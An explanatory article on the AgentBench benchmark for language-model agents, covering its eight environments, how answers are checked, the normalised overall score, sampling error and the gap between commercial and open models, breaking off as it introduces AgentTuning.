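# AgentBench (2023) and the early measurement of language models as agents

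## What the eight environments ask of a model and how answers are checked

AgentBench is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring, for large language models that act as agents, meaning that they pursue a goal by taking actions in an environment and reading the results. An environment is the program the agent acts in, such as a Linux shell, a database or a simulated shop. Researchers at Tsinghua University, with co-authors at Ohio State University and the University of California, Berkeley, released the benchmark in August 2023 and presented it at the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). In *AgentBench*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested 29 models in eight environments and found that the best commercial models, which users reach only through a maker's paid interface, did far better than the open models they tried, whose weights anyone can download.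 How far readers can trust that finding depends first on what the tasks require and what the checkers accept as success.

### Background and definition

In 2023, programs such as AutoGPT, BabyAGI and AgentGPT drew wide public interest. They give a language model a goal and let it work through the steps on its own. Researchers had few good ways to measure how well this worked. Many tests of language agents used text games such as TextWorld and Jericho, which offer a closed list of actions and mostly test common sense. Richer simulators of video games, screens and indoor scenes existed, but they required models that could process images, and Liu and colleagues considered them far from the practical uses of language models. Most agent benchmarks also covered a single environment, so a good result might reflect skill at only one kind of task.

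AgentBench tests text-only models in eight environments, all formally described as partially observable Markov decision processes. The description has six parts: the environment's possible states, the agent's possible actions, a rule for how actions change the state, a rule for rewards, the task instructions, and the observations the agent receives. "Partially observable" means that the agent never sees the whole state. In a Linux shell, for example, it sees the output of its last command but not the contents of the disk. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, not on how the environment got there. The notation makes the next state a fixed function of those two things, which suits a shell better than a card game against an opponent that may move at random.

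### Three versions of the paper

The August 2023 version of *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) covered 25 models and 1,141 test items, and it left out open models above 30 billion parameters. A revision in October 2023 covered 27 models and 1,091 items. The ICLR text added Claude 3 Opus and GLM-4, bringing the total to 29 models, and has 1,014 items. The team cut items from two environments, reducing the puzzles from 100 to 50 in the first revision and web browsing from 177 items to 100 in the second. The paper's address on the preprint server arXiv leads to the 27-model text, but the ICLR text takes precedence where the two differ.

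In 2023 the team published a small development set and withheld the test set, but the ICLR version of the paper describes all the datasets as public. The training data for later models could therefore have included the test items.

### The tasks at a glance

Liu and colleagues count five environments as new and three as adaptations of existing benchmarks. Three of the new ones still build on earlier work, since the database and knowledge-graph questions come largely from older datasets and the card game comes from a student competition at Tsinghua. The team added the interactive setting and the checking to these three.

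| Environment | Origin | Example task | Test items | Expected turns | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | New | Count the non-empty directories inside /etc | 144 | 8 | Success rate |
| Database | New | Find how many medals the United States won | 300 | 5 | Success rate |
| Knowledge graph | New | Find cyclones similar to Hurricane Marie that affected eastern North America | 150 | 15 | F1 |
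| Digital card game | New | Beat another player with a team of four fish | 20 | 30 | Weighted reward |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | New | Uncover the story behind a strange event through yes-or-no questions | 50 | 25 | Game progress |
| Household | ALFWorld | Put a clean bar of soap on the countertop | 50 | 35 | Success rate |
| Web shopping | WebShop | Buy a queen-size bedspread in redwood for under $70 | 200 | 5 | Partial reward |
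| Web browsing | Mind2Web | Find a recent, popular forum post and upvote it | 100 | 10 | Step success rate |

A turn is one exchange in which the model acts and the environment returns a result. The paper's appendix gives larger item counts for several environments, such as 500 for shopping and 134 for household tasks. These match an extended set in the paper's first version, but the main results use the smaller counts in the table. The overall score averages all eight environments, so the 20 card games together count as much as the 300 database tasks.

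### Code: shell, database and knowledge graph

The operating-system environment has the strictest checker. Each run starts with a container, an isolated copy of the Linux system Ubuntu. A set-up script prepares whatever the task needs, such as files or user accounts, and another script can run once the shell opens. The model then reads the instruction and the problem. On each turn it writes down a thought and either runs shell commands or ends the task, giving an answer if the problem calls for one. It fails if it goes past eight turns. Every prompt includes a solved example in which the agent has to count the files in the directory /etc. The agent lists the directory, but the output is too long to show in full, so it decides to count the files with a command. It runs `ls -1 /etc | wc -l`, reads 220 and submits that number.

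A chain of scripts then checks the model's answer. The first script takes the answer as input, and each later one takes the answer and the outputs of all earlier scripts. For the file count, one script could compute the true number and the next could compare it with the model's. The model passes only if every script ends with exit code 0, which means the script finished without error. Some tasks require a change to the system instead of an answer, such as making a set of files read-only. For these, the scripts inspect the system afterwards, so any sequence of commands that leaves it in the right state passes.

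This kind of checker gives no credit for near misses and does not need a language model to interpret the answer. However, it accepts only answers that match the task writer's reading of the question. The command in the demonstration counts subdirectories as well as files, so a model that took "files" literally would get a different number.

About half of the 144 tasks came from people. The team gathered 6,000 problems from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Eight annotators with programming degrees picked hard ones and wrote the scripts, spending roughly two hours on each problem. GPT-4, which was also one of the models tested, generated most of the other half, and the team kept only items whose reference solution passed the checking scripts.

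In the database environment, the agent sends commands in SQL, the standard database language, to a real MySQL server. When the task is to retrieve information, the agent's answer must match the stored answer exactly, except that the checker ignores order and treats 5 and 5.0 as the same. When the task is to insert or update rows, the checker compares a hash, a short fingerprint of the table's contents, with the hash of the correctly altered table. The overall success rate is the equally weighted mean of the rates for selecting, inserting and updating.

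GPT-3.5 wrote the inserting and updating tasks, since the source datasets held only questions. To see whether this skewed the results, Liu and colleagues had Claude 2 redo a small batch. GPT-4's score on updates rose from 32% to 66%, and GPT-3.5's rose from 66% to 92%. AgentBench infers that large biases are unlikely, because GPT-3.5 stayed ahead on updates and GPT-4 on inserts. That is a fair inference about the ranking, but GPT-4's score on updates is a poor guide to how often it could update a database in general, since the score doubled when another model prepared the tasks.

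A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, such as a person and a profession. The agent works with Freebase, which has more than 45 million entities and 3 billion facts, far too much to put in a prompt. It explores the graph through seven tools, such as listing an entity's relations, following a relation, or intersecting two sets. AgentBench kept only questions that need at least five tool calls, and it allows at most 15 actions. To make the task easier, the prompt names the entities to start from and includes a full worked example, because without one the models produced almost nothing relevant.

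Answers here are sets, and the metric is F1, calculated as 2PR/(P + R). Precision P is the share of returned items that are correct, and recall R is the share of correct items that the agent returned. If four cyclones fit the question and the agent returns only two of them, precision is 1, recall is 0.5, and F1 is about 0.67. An average F1 of 50 out of 100 could come from a model that answers half the questions perfectly and scores zero on the rest, or from one that scores 50 on every question. The team also computed exact matches, but the main results give only F1.

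### Games: cards, puzzles and household tasks

In the card game, Aquawar, two teams of four fish fight each other. Each fish has an attack, an active skill and a passive skill, and the side with more fish alive at the end wins. In the full rules, a player also guesses the hidden identities of the opponent's fish. In the first version of the paper, Liu and colleagues wrote that the original design "could be too complicated for existing LLMs", so they cut the choice to four types of fish and had models play one stage without the guessing and one with it. According to the ICLR appendix, each side picks four fish from a pool of ten types, but the sample prompts still give both sides the same four as before. The opponent is a simple program that plays either at random or by a few fixed priorities. A model gets five chances to produce a legal move before it forfeits.

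The main text of the ICLR paper gives win rate as the metric, as the first version did, but the appendix defines the score as 0.7 times the win rate plus 0.3 times the damage rate, which is the damage dealt as a share of total health. A model that lost every game but dealt 60% of the possible damage would score 18 out of 100, so a low score in this environment doesn't necessarily mean that a model won any games. With only 20 items, one extra win raises the score by at least 3.5 points.

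In the lateral thinking puzzles, the agent reads a strange story and has to work out what really happened by asking questions that the host can answer with "yes", "no" or "irrelevant". GPT-3.5 is the host and may give hints when the agent is stuck. It also does the scoring. Before play, it condenses the true story into key points. During play, it turns the agent's confirmed guesses into statements and judges whether those statements contain each point. Game progress is the share of key points reached.

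The automatic host, GPT-3.5, is the least reliable checker of the eight, because a single error can both mislead the player and distort the score. GPT-3.5 was also one of the models under test, so in some games it was both host and player. Liu and colleagues compared the host with human judges and found it too lenient on two secondary measures, especially towards open models. They report that its assessment of game progress matched human judgement, but give no figures for the agreement.

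The household environment, ALFWorld, describes a room in text and lists the permitted actions, such as going to a cabinet, opening it or taking an object. The simulator tracks whether, for example, the soap is clean and on the countertop, so judging success requires no interpretation. Each prompt contains one solved task of the same category. The attempt fails when the model uses up its actions or produces the same output three times in a row.

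The first version introduced another aid, which the ICLR appendix keeps. When a model's output is not valid, the test program uses a measure of word overlap called BLEU to find the closest permitted action, and carries that out instead. One transcript in the appendix suggests this could also do harm. GPT-3.5, standing at the first cabinet, asks to examine the second, and the environment replies that the first cabinet is closed. The program probably substituted examining the first cabinet because the model had not yet walked to the second. GPT-3.5 apologises, opens the first cabinet, closes it and tries again, over and over. In the same task, GPT-4 announces that it has failed instead of giving a valid action, and the environment replies only that nothing happens, so the program did not turn every invalid output into a useful move.

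### Web: shopping and browsing

WebShop is a simulated store with about a million products taken from Amazon. Its makers tested it on models they had trained for the purpose, whereas Liu and colleagues gave models instructions and one example only. The agent searches, clicks and finally buys, and the environment then compares the purchase with the request:

reward = (matching attributes + matching options + 1 if the price is within the limit) ÷ (requested attributes + requested options + 1) × type factor

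The type factor depends on how much the words in the purchased product's title overlap with those in the intended product's title. It is 1 for a good match, 0.5 or 0.1 for weaker matches, and 0 for no match.

The example in the prompt is a request for a long-lasting 6.76-ounce bottle of the perfume L'Eau d'Issey for less than $100. The agent finds the perfume at $64.98, selects the right size and buys it. With "long lasting" counted as one attribute and the bottle size as one option, the reward is (1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3 × 1 = 1, provided the product has the attribute. If the agent had not selected a size, the reward would still have been (1 + 0 + 1) ÷ 3, or 0.67, though the bottle might be the wrong size. A model that made this kind of mistake on every purchase would average 67 out of 100 without fulfilling any request. Shopping scores are higher than those in any other environment, at least partly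 because of partial credit.

Mind2Web, the source of the browsing tasks, consists of recorded visits to real websites. Annotators set a goal, carried it out, and saved the page and their action at every step. AgentBench takes its items from the part of the collection meant to test whether a model can handle unfamiliar kinds of site. At each step the agent receives the goal, the earlier actions and part of the page, and it must choose an element and whether to click it, type in it or select an option from it. The step counts as correct only if both the element and the action match the recording, so a step on a different but sensible route to the same goal would count as an error.

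Raw web pages were too unwieldy for the models of the time, so a small language model trained to rank page elements first selects the top ten. The agent then chooses among them in multiple-choice questions with five candidates each. The ranking model therefore does much of the work of finding the right element, such as a button. Mind2Web's own evaluation of GPT-3.5 used the top fifty, so Liu and colleagues caution that their results for that model may differ.

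The metric obscures more here than anywhere else in the benchmark, because it measures the share of steps a model gets right, while a user cares whether the flight is booked. A model that got 90% of steps right, with independent errors, would complete only about 35% of ten-step tasks, because 0.9 to the tenth power is 0.35. The models of 2023 were far below 90%. The highest browsing score in the final results was 29, meaning 29% of steps. Liu and colleagues chose the step measure because even the best models finished only a single-digit percentage of whole tasks, as they wrote in the first version and repeated in the ICLR appendix.

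## Running the test and computing the score

The eight environments have different tasks and checkers, but Liu and colleagues used much the same procedure for all of them and combined the results into one score. Both the procedure and the scoring formula affect how large the differences between models look.

### From prompt to answer

A run uses three programs that communicate over the web. One hosts the model, one hosts the environments, and one hands out the tasks and collects the results. Researchers can therefore test any model that answers requests at a web address. A full pass through the test set takes about 11,000 calls to the model.

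The first message contains the instructions, the task and usually a worked example. On each turn, the model replies with a thought and an action in the same message. This format comes from ReAct, an earlier method that combined actions with chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning first. Some older models could only continue a text, so they received the conversation as a script with the speakers labelled.

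Liu and colleagues set the temperature to 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, the unit of text it reads and writes, and at 0 it always picks the most likely one. The first version of the paper made an exception for the card game, but the ICLR version applies the setting to every task. Each model gets one attempt per task, with some leeway for invalid moves in the card game and the household tasks.

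The test program also limits how much of the conversation it sends to the model. Models divide text into tokens differently, so the program estimates length by the same rule for all of them, counting a word of n letters as n/6 tokens, rounded up. When the conversation exceeds 3,500 tokens, the program keeps the first message but drops the oldest turns after it until the rest fits. It then adds a notice giving the number of messages removed.

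In a long household task, a model could therefore lose the record of which cabinets it has already searched. Most attempts that ended normally were too short for this to matter. Their median length was 1,850 tokens, and the vast majority were under 3,000. But these figures exclude attempts that ran out of turns, which averaged 25.5 turns, compared with about 8 for those that ended normally.

### What a single plain attempt leaves out

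By 2023 researchers could get better results from the same model by sampling many answers and combining them, having the model criticise a failed attempt and try again, or having it search through alternative plans. Liu and colleagues used only plain chain-of-thought prompting because they considered it "the easiest, cheapest, and most common way" to deploy an agent. This is a reasonable way to compare models as ordinary users would meet them, and it keeps the cost down, but the scores don't show how well a model could do with the other methods.

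A single attempt per task also doesn't show how consistent a model is. Suppose one model always solves the same 40% of tasks, while another has a 40% chance on every task. Both would score about 40%. But the second is much more useful to a user who can check the result and try again, because with three independent attempts per task it would solve about 78% of tasks (1 − 0.6³ ≈ 0.78), while the first would still solve 40%.

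The fixed prompt format also affects scores. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) reran six of the environments in a shared test program where models fill in structured tool calls instead of writing actions as free text, keeping the original rules for success. On the database tasks, GPT-3.5 rose from 36.7 to 63.3 and the open model Llama-2-70B rose from 13.0 to 55.5, so the gap shrank from 23.7 points to 7.8. Based on the transcripts, Zhu and colleagues attribute GPT-3.5's gain largely to fewer replies that the program could not parse.

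Other scores fell, including Llama-2-70B's, which dropped from 21.3 to 0.6 in the card game and from 19.0 to zero in web browsing. Besides the action format, the rerun also changed the system prompt and set a common limit of 20 steps. Both the old and new scores measure a model together with the program around it, so the old scores weren't errors, and the new ones don't show the models' true ability.

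GPT-3.5's database score on AgentBench rose from 15.0 in the first version of the paper to 36.7 in the ICLR version. The test had 300 items both times, and Liu and colleagues list the same version of the model, so changes to the test probably caused the increase.

### How an attempt ends

AgentBench sorts attempts by finish reason, meaning how they ended. There are five:

- **Completed:** the attempt ends normally, for example because the model submits an answer.
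- **Context limit:** the conversation is longer than the model can read. This happened only with text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, two older OpenAI models. Liu and colleagues give their limit as 2,048 tokens, so a conversation could be too long for them and still fall below the 3,500-token cut.
- **Invalid format:** the reply does not follow the required layout. In one database task, GPT-4 explained how to write an update command and gave a generic template, but left out both the "Action" label and a usable command.
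- **Invalid action:** the layout is right, but the action is not among those permitted or has the wrong details, such as opening a cabinet that does not exist.
- **Turn limit:** the model uses up its turns or keeps repeating itself. The paper calls this "Task Limit Exceeded".

A completed attempt can still be incorrect. If a model miscounts the files in a directory and submits the wrong number, the attempt counts as completed, but the model fails the task. The share of completed attempts can therefore be much higher than the success rate.

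Liu and colleagues examined the attempts that hit the turn limit and concluded that the main cause was repetition. In more than 90% of them, at least two of the last ten replies had a Rouge-L score of 0.8 or higher. Rouge-L measures shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1. They looked only at messages sent before the program began dropping any, so lost history cannot explain the repetition.

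The threshold may overstate the problem, though. "Action: go to cabinet 1" and "Action: go to cabinet 2" share four of their five words in order, which gives a score of 0.8, but a model searching a room sensibly would produce both.

### The overall score

Scores run much higher in some environments than in others. The average model scored 30.7 in web shopping but only 3.5 in the lateral thinking puzzles. To put the environments on a common scale, Liu and colleagues divide each of a model's scores by the average score in that environment, and then take the mean of the eight results:

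overall score = (s₁/m₁ + s₂/m₂ + … + s₈/m₈) ÷ 8

Here s is the model's score in an environment, and m is the average score in that environment across a fixed pool of models. The pool holds 27 of the 29 models because the team added Claude 3 Opus and GLM-4 after setting the averages. A model that matched the average in every environment would score 1.

The table shows this calculation for GPT-4 and CodeLlama-34B. CodeLlama-34B, a version of Meta's Llama 2 with extra training on code, had the highest overall score of any open model.

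| Environment | Pool average | GPT-4 score | GPT-4 ratio | CodeLlama-34B score | CodeLlama-34B ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 10.8 | 42.4 | 3.93 | 2.8 | 0.26 |
| Database | 13.0 | 32.0 | 2.46 | 14.0 | 1.08 |
| Knowledge graph | 13.9 | 58.8 | 4.23 | 23.5 | 1.69 |
| Digital card game | 12.0 | 74.5 | 6.21 | 8.4 | 0.70 |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | 3.5 | 16.6 | 4.74 | 0.7 | 0.20 |
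| Household | 13.0 | 78.0 | 6.00 | 4.0 | 0.31 |
| Web shopping | 30.7 | 61.1 | 1.99 | 52.1 | 1.70 |
| Web browsing | 11.6 | 29.0 | 2.50 | 20.0 | 1.72 |
| **Mean** | **13.6** | **49.1** | **4.01** | **15.7** | **0.96** |

GPT-4's eight ratios add up to 32.06, and dividing by 8 gives 4.01.

This method is meant to keep environments with high scores, such as shopping, from dominating the overall score. With a plain mean, shopping would supply 28% of the average model's total and the puzzles 3%, whereas after the division each supplies an eighth. For CodeLlama-34B, shopping would make up 42% of a plain total, compared with 22% of the adjusted one.

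The main drawback is that a model's score depends on which other models were in the pool. Of the 27 models, 19 were open, most of them weak, and they lowered the averages. If the pool had contained only the eight commercial models, GPT-4's overall score would have been about 1.83 instead of 4.01 for the same performance. Its lead over CodeLlama-34B would have been 3.6 to 1 instead of 4.2 to 1.

The division also gives the most weight to environments where most models fail. The three game environments contain 120 of the 1,014 test items but make up about 53% of GPT-4's total, compared with 43% under a plain mean. Many open models scored at or near zero in the card game and the household tasks, so the averages there are low and GPT-4's ratios are high. One point in the puzzles adds nearly nine times as much to the overall score as one point in shopping, even though the puzzles have the least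 reliable checker.

GPT-4's plain mean is 3.1 times CodeLlama-34B's. Ranking by the plain mean leaves the top seven models in the same order and every commercial model above every open one. The choice of formula therefore has little effect on which models lead, but it considerably changes how far ahead they appear.

The overall score can be misleading on its own. GPT-4's fell from 4.41 in the paper's first version to 4.01 in the ICLR version, even though its plain mean rose from 43.7 to 49.1. The score fell because the pool of models had become stronger, which raised six of the eight task averages. The database average rose from 8 to 13.0, and the shopping average from 21 to 30.7. With the old averages, GPT-4's later results would have given it 4.96. Some of the underlying scores are not comparable between versions either, because the team cut test items and changed the card game's metric.

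Liu and colleagues meant the averages to stay fixed so that later studies could compare their results. This works as long as everyone uses the same averages, as the team did when it added Claude 3 Opus and GLM-4. Anyone citing an overall score should say which version it comes from.

### Sampling error and repeated runs

The test items are a small sample of the tasks an agent could face, so a different sample would give somewhat different scores. For a success rate p on n tasks, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). GPT-4 scored 78% on 50 household tasks, which gives a standard error of √(0.78 × 0.22/50), or about 6 percentage points. It scored 42.4% on 144 shell tasks, with a standard error of about 4 points. The usual 95% range extends roughly two standard errors either way, so it is about 66–90% for the household tasks and 34–50% for the shell tasks.

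Small differences in the results therefore mean little. Claude 3 Opus scored 70% on the household tasks, completing only four fewer than GPT-4. That 8-point difference is less than one standard error if the two samples are treated as independent. Comparing the models task by task could be more precise, since both faced the same tasks, but it would require each model's individual results. By contrast, no open model scored above 12% on the household tasks, and chance in the choice of tasks cannot plausibly explain a gap that large.

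Errors in one environment have less effect on the overall score. A six-point difference on the household tasks changes it by only about 0.06. But the standard error covers only the choice of tasks, and the same model can also get different results when it repeats the same tasks.

Liu and colleagues chose temperature 0 "to ensure reproducible results", but in practice it does not ensure them. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran coding agents ten times in each set-up, for a total of 60,000 attempts at tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. Results still varied at temperature 0, and with one model they varied more than at 0.6. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the scores of single runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation at temperature 0 was still above 1.5 points because of differences in how the computing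 systems handled the requests. In a task with many turns, one changed command can change the rest of the attempt.

More runs make it possible to detect smaller improvements, but the number needed grows quickly as the improvement shrinks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an estimate from the same data that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs and a 1-point improvement about 36. Those figures are for a benchmark of 500 tasks and don't apply directly to AgentBench, whose environments have between 20 and 300 tasks each, but they suggest that one run per model is too few to settle close comparisons.

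### What the paper discloses

Readers can judge these problems only if a paper explains how its authors ran the test. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, scored twelve well-known papers on five fields:

- **Benchmark identity:** the version, the set of tasks and the grader.
- **Harness:** the program around the model, including its prompts, tools, stopping rules and an exact identifier for the environment's software.
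- **Inference settings:** the model, temperature, number of attempts and date of the run.
- **Cost:** tokens, time or money.
- **Failures:** counts for each kind of failure.

Each field gets 0, 0.5 or 1, and the final score is the unweighted mean of the fields that apply. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, compared with 0.66 for four papers on static benchmarks, where a model answers without acting in an environment. None of the agent papers reported the cost of running the models. Without the harness field, which does not apply to static benchmarks, the agent papers would average slightly less, about 0.36. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's figures therefore do not support theirationale that this field partly explains the gap.

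AgentBench scored 0.70, the highest of the eight agent papers. It got full marks for identity, inference settings and failures, half for the harness and none for cost. It lost half the harness mark because it gives no exact identifier for the environment software, so someone repeating the test could end up with a slightly different system. On cost, Liu and colleagues give only the number of model calls. They acknowledge that Zhipu AI paid for all the computing and model access. Zhipu and Tsinghua develop GLM-4, which came third in the results.

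One person did all the scoring in a single pass, and some of the marks could easily have been different. The full mark for inference settings was borderline, because the paper does not give the dates of the runs or the software used to run the open models. Half a mark there would have lowered AgentBench's score to 0.60, while half a mark for the call count would have raised it to 0.80. The audit is also inconsistent about benchmark identity: its text gives all eight agent papers half a mark, but its table gives AgentBench a full mark.

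Moghadasi and Ghaderi stress that they measured disclosure, not quality. For example, AgentBench earned its mark for inference settings partly by making clear that each model had one attempt per task, but results from single attempts cannot show how much a model's score would vary from run to run.

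## Judging the gap between commercial and open models

AgentBench's single attempts on small samples cannot reliably rank models with similar scores, but the gap between commercial and open models was wide. All ten commercial models scored above 1 overall, and all 19 open models scored below 1. GPT-4 came first with 4.01 and led in six of the eight environments, while the best open model, CodeLlama-34B, scored 0.96. Liu and colleagues initially tested eight commercial models, which averaged 2.15, compared with 0.51 for the open models. They later added Claude 3 Opus and GLM-4, which raised the commercial average to 2.32.

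### The results

The table lists the scores of seven commercial models, then five open ones. After the overall score, the columns run from the environment with the most expected turns to those with the fewest.

| Model | Overall | Household | Card game | Puzzles | Knowledge graph | Browsing | Shell | Database | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.01 | 78.0 | 74.5 | 16.6 | 58.8 | 29.0 | 42.4 | 32.0 | 61.1 |
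| Claude 3 Opus | 3.11 | 70.0 | 44.5 | 14.3 | 34.6 | 26.0 | 22.9 | 51.7 | 27.9 |
| GLM-4 | 2.89 | 34.0 | 34.1 | 14.2 | 46.3 | 27.0 | 29.2 | 42.3 | 61.6 |
| Claude 2 | 2.49 | 54.0 | 55.5 | 8.4 | 41.3 | 0.0 | 18.1 | 27.3 | 61.4 |
| Claude 1.3 | 2.44 | 58.0 | 40.9 | 8.2 | 38.9 | 25.0 | 9.7 | 22.0 | 55.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.32 | 16.0 | 33.7 | 10.5 | 25.9 | 20.0 | 32.6 | 36.7 | 64.1 |
| text-davinci-002 | 1.25 | 16.0 | 11.8 | 0.5 | 41.5 | 9.0 | 8.3 | 16.7 | 56.3 |
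| CodeLlama-34B | 0.96 | 4.0 | 8.4 | 0.7 | 23.5 | 20.0 | 2.8 | 14.0 | 52.1 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.93 | 8.0 | 0.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 | 12.0 | 10.4 | 6.7 | 41.7 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.78 | 2.0 | 21.3 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 19.0 | 9.7 | 13.0 | 5.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.77 | 6.0 | 26.4 | 0.0 | 3.6 | 13.0 | 4.2 | 11.7 | 25.3 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 0.56 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.4 | 14.0 | 3.5 | 9.7 | 43.8 |

The two groups overlap more than their averages suggest. In six environments, at least one open model beat at least one commercial model. Only in the database and household tasks did every commercial model beat every open one. The lowest-scoring commercial model, text-davinci-002, is 0.29 ahead of CodeLlama-34B, while GPT-4 is 0.90 ahead of Claude 3 Opus.

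The groups also differ in more than openness. Liu and colleagues left out open models with more than 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, because they lacked the computing power to run them. The makers of the commercial models did not disclose their sizes. The result therefore applies to the small and medium-sized open models of 2023 and does not show how a much larger open model would have done. In the October 2023 abstract, Liu and colleagues described a disparity with open competitors in general, but in the final abstract they limited the claim to many open models of up to 70 billion parameters.

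Zhipu AI funded the study, which is a reason for some caution about the third-place ranking of its own model, GLM-4. But the funding can hardly explain the gap between commercial and open models, since competitors made the two models ranked above GLM-4.

### Planning or format?

Liu and colleagues recorded how attempts ended in each environment and averaged the results across the 27 models in the original line-up. The table shows these finish reasons alongside the average scores of the eight commercial and 19 open models. It leaves out the context limit, which ended at most 3.5% of attempts in any environment.

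| Environment | Completed | Invalid format | Invalid action | Turn limit | Commercial average | Open average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 75.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 23.9% | 19.7 | 7.0 |
| Database | 37.9% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 8.0% | 23.6 | 8.6 |
| Knowledge graph | 30.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 67.9% | 35.6 | 4.7 |
| Digital card game | 51.2% | 38.5% | 10.2% | 0.0% | 30.2 | 4.4 |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | 14.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.5% | 8.5 | 1.3 |
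| Household | 13.1% | 0.0% | 64.1% | 22.1% | 36.3 | 3.3 |
| Web shopping | 54.9% | 17.2% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 58.8 | 18.9 |
| Web browsing | 56.6% | 0.0% | 8.4% | 35.0% | 15.6 | 9.9 |

AgentBench's labels for failed attempts partly reflect each environment's rules. This complicates the interpretation by Liu and colleagues, who call the turn limit the main cause of failure and take it as a sign of weak reasoning and decision-making. The database program ends an attempt at the first reply that fits no permitted pattern. In the shop, an invalid action has no effect, so a model that never masters the format can carry on until it runs out of turns. In the household tasks, an invalid action can mean that the model ignored the list of permitted actions or lost track of the room.

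Invalid formats and actions ended 24.0% of open models' attempts, compared with 10.6% for commercial models. Open models also reached the turn limit more often (36.9% against 24.9%) and completed fewer attempts (39.1% against 61.5%). These differences are not enough to explain the gap in average scores. If both groups had done equally well in the attempts they completed, the commercial average would be about 1.6 times the open average, but it is 4.2 times as high. The estimate is rough, partly because the puzzles give credit for progress even when a model runs out of turns. The paper's counts of invalid formats are also inconsistent, with an average of 13.6% over environments but 9.1% over models.

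The shell tasks support the same conclusion. Hardly any attempts at them ended with an invalid format or action, yet commercial models scored 2.8 times as high as open ones. The ratio is the same in the database tasks, where more than half of all attempts failed because of invalid formatting. However, the shell program also stops when a reply is neither a command nor an answer, and it may count some of those attempts as completed.

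In the card game, by contrast, format probably decided most of the open models' results. Thirteen of the 19 scored 0.3 or less. One ordinary attack takes 100 of the opposing team's 1,600 health points, which adds about 1.9 points to the score even in a lost game. So in most of their games these models did not land a single attack, presumably because they forfeited for lack of a legal move. Their scores are almost no evidence of how well they handle strategy, although the card game contributes more than any other environment to GPT-4's overall score.

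The gap also grows with the length of the task. In the four environments with 15 or more expected turns, the commercial average is between 6 and 11 times the open average. In the other four, it is between 1.6 and 3.1 times as high. A modest difference in reliability per turn can have this effect. Suppose one model avoids serious errors on 98% of turns and another on 90%. Over 5 turns, their chances of an error-free attempt are 90% and 59%, but over 30 turns they are 55% and 4%. Planning mistakes and format mistakes both build up in this way, so the pattern doesn't show which kind is responsible. It suggests, though, that the widest gaps overstate how much worse the open models were on any one turn.

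Recovering from errors has little to do with following a format. In one database task, Claude 2 wrote a query without quoting a column name that contained spaces. It fixed this after the server returned an error, then fixed the same mistake in the table name and got its result. Liu and colleagues report that models that could correct themselves like this scored much higher on the database tasks.

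Some scores are so odd that they may reflect technical problems. Claude 2 scored 0 in web browsing, where the older Claude 1.3 scored 25 and even the model that came last overall scored 1. A model that got only 5% of steps right would have less than a 1% chance of scoring zero on 100 steps. Perhaps the test program could not read the layout of Claude 2's answers, or the model always chose "None of the above", which is an option at every step. Liu and colleagues do not explain the zero in their discussion of the results or their error analysis. A browsing score of 25 would raise Claude 2's overall score from 2.49 to 2.76 but leave it fourth. Claude 3 Opus's 27.9 in shopping is also suspicious, since the older Claude 1.3 and Claude 2 scored 55.7 and 61.4.

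### Alignment data, code and size

Liu and colleagues also compared pairs of open models to see which kinds of training help. Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-13B start from the same base model, but Vicuna's makers trained it further on conversations with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 that users had shared. Vicuna scored 0.93 and Llama-2-13B scored 0.77. Liu and colleagues conclude that high-quality alignment data, meaning examples of how to respond to users, is key to better agents.

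The conclusion may well be right, but a comparison of one pair of models is weak evidence for it. Vicuna leads Llama-2-13B by 0.16, but the puzzles alone add 0.29 to Vicuna's score and nothing to Llama-2-13B's. GPT-3.5 hosted and scored the puzzles, so a model trained on its conversations may have had an advantage. Without the puzzles, Llama-2-13B would lead, but it gains almost 0.29 from the card game, and Vicuna leads again if both games are removed.

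The evidence on training with code is also mixed. Liu and colleagues wrote in their October 2023 abstract that it could improve agents, but in the final abstract they called its effects "ambivalent". The scores support the later wording. CodeLlama scored higher overall than Llama 2 at 7 billion parameters (0.50 to 0.34) but lower at 13 billion (0.56 to 0.77). It did much better on the shopping task at both sizes.

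Liu and colleagues suggest that code training helps models follow a set procedure, such as the shopping example in the prompt, but may weaken their general thinking. They point to the card game, where both of these CodeLlama models scored zero. A zero means the models dealt no damage, so they probably never made a legal move, in which case the score doesn't measure their thinking. Liu and colleagues also cite the shell tasks, but at equal sizes the two series differ there by only one task out of 144, and each series leads once.

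The most surprising result is that Llama-2-70B scored 0.78, barely above the 0.77 of the much smaller Llama-2-13B. Liu and colleagues reran the tests and got the same result. They suggest that the larger model had too little training data for its size, since both models were trained on 2 trillion tokens, or that it was not trained well enough to follow instructions. The larger model completed only 30.6% of its attempts, compared with 39.7% for the smaller one, and reached the turn limit more often.

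### AgentTuning

A team at Tsinghua and Zhipu that overlapped with AgentBench's soon tried to close the gap. In *AgentTuning*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 2 on transcripts of successful agents. GPT-4 attempted tasks from six AgentBench environments, all but the card game and the puzzles, and GPT-3.5 did some of the web browsing. From 35,341 instructions, the team kept 1,866 transcripts, requiring full marks except in web browsing, where two-thirds was enough. They mixed one part transcripts with four parts general conversations and trained models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, which they called AgentLM.

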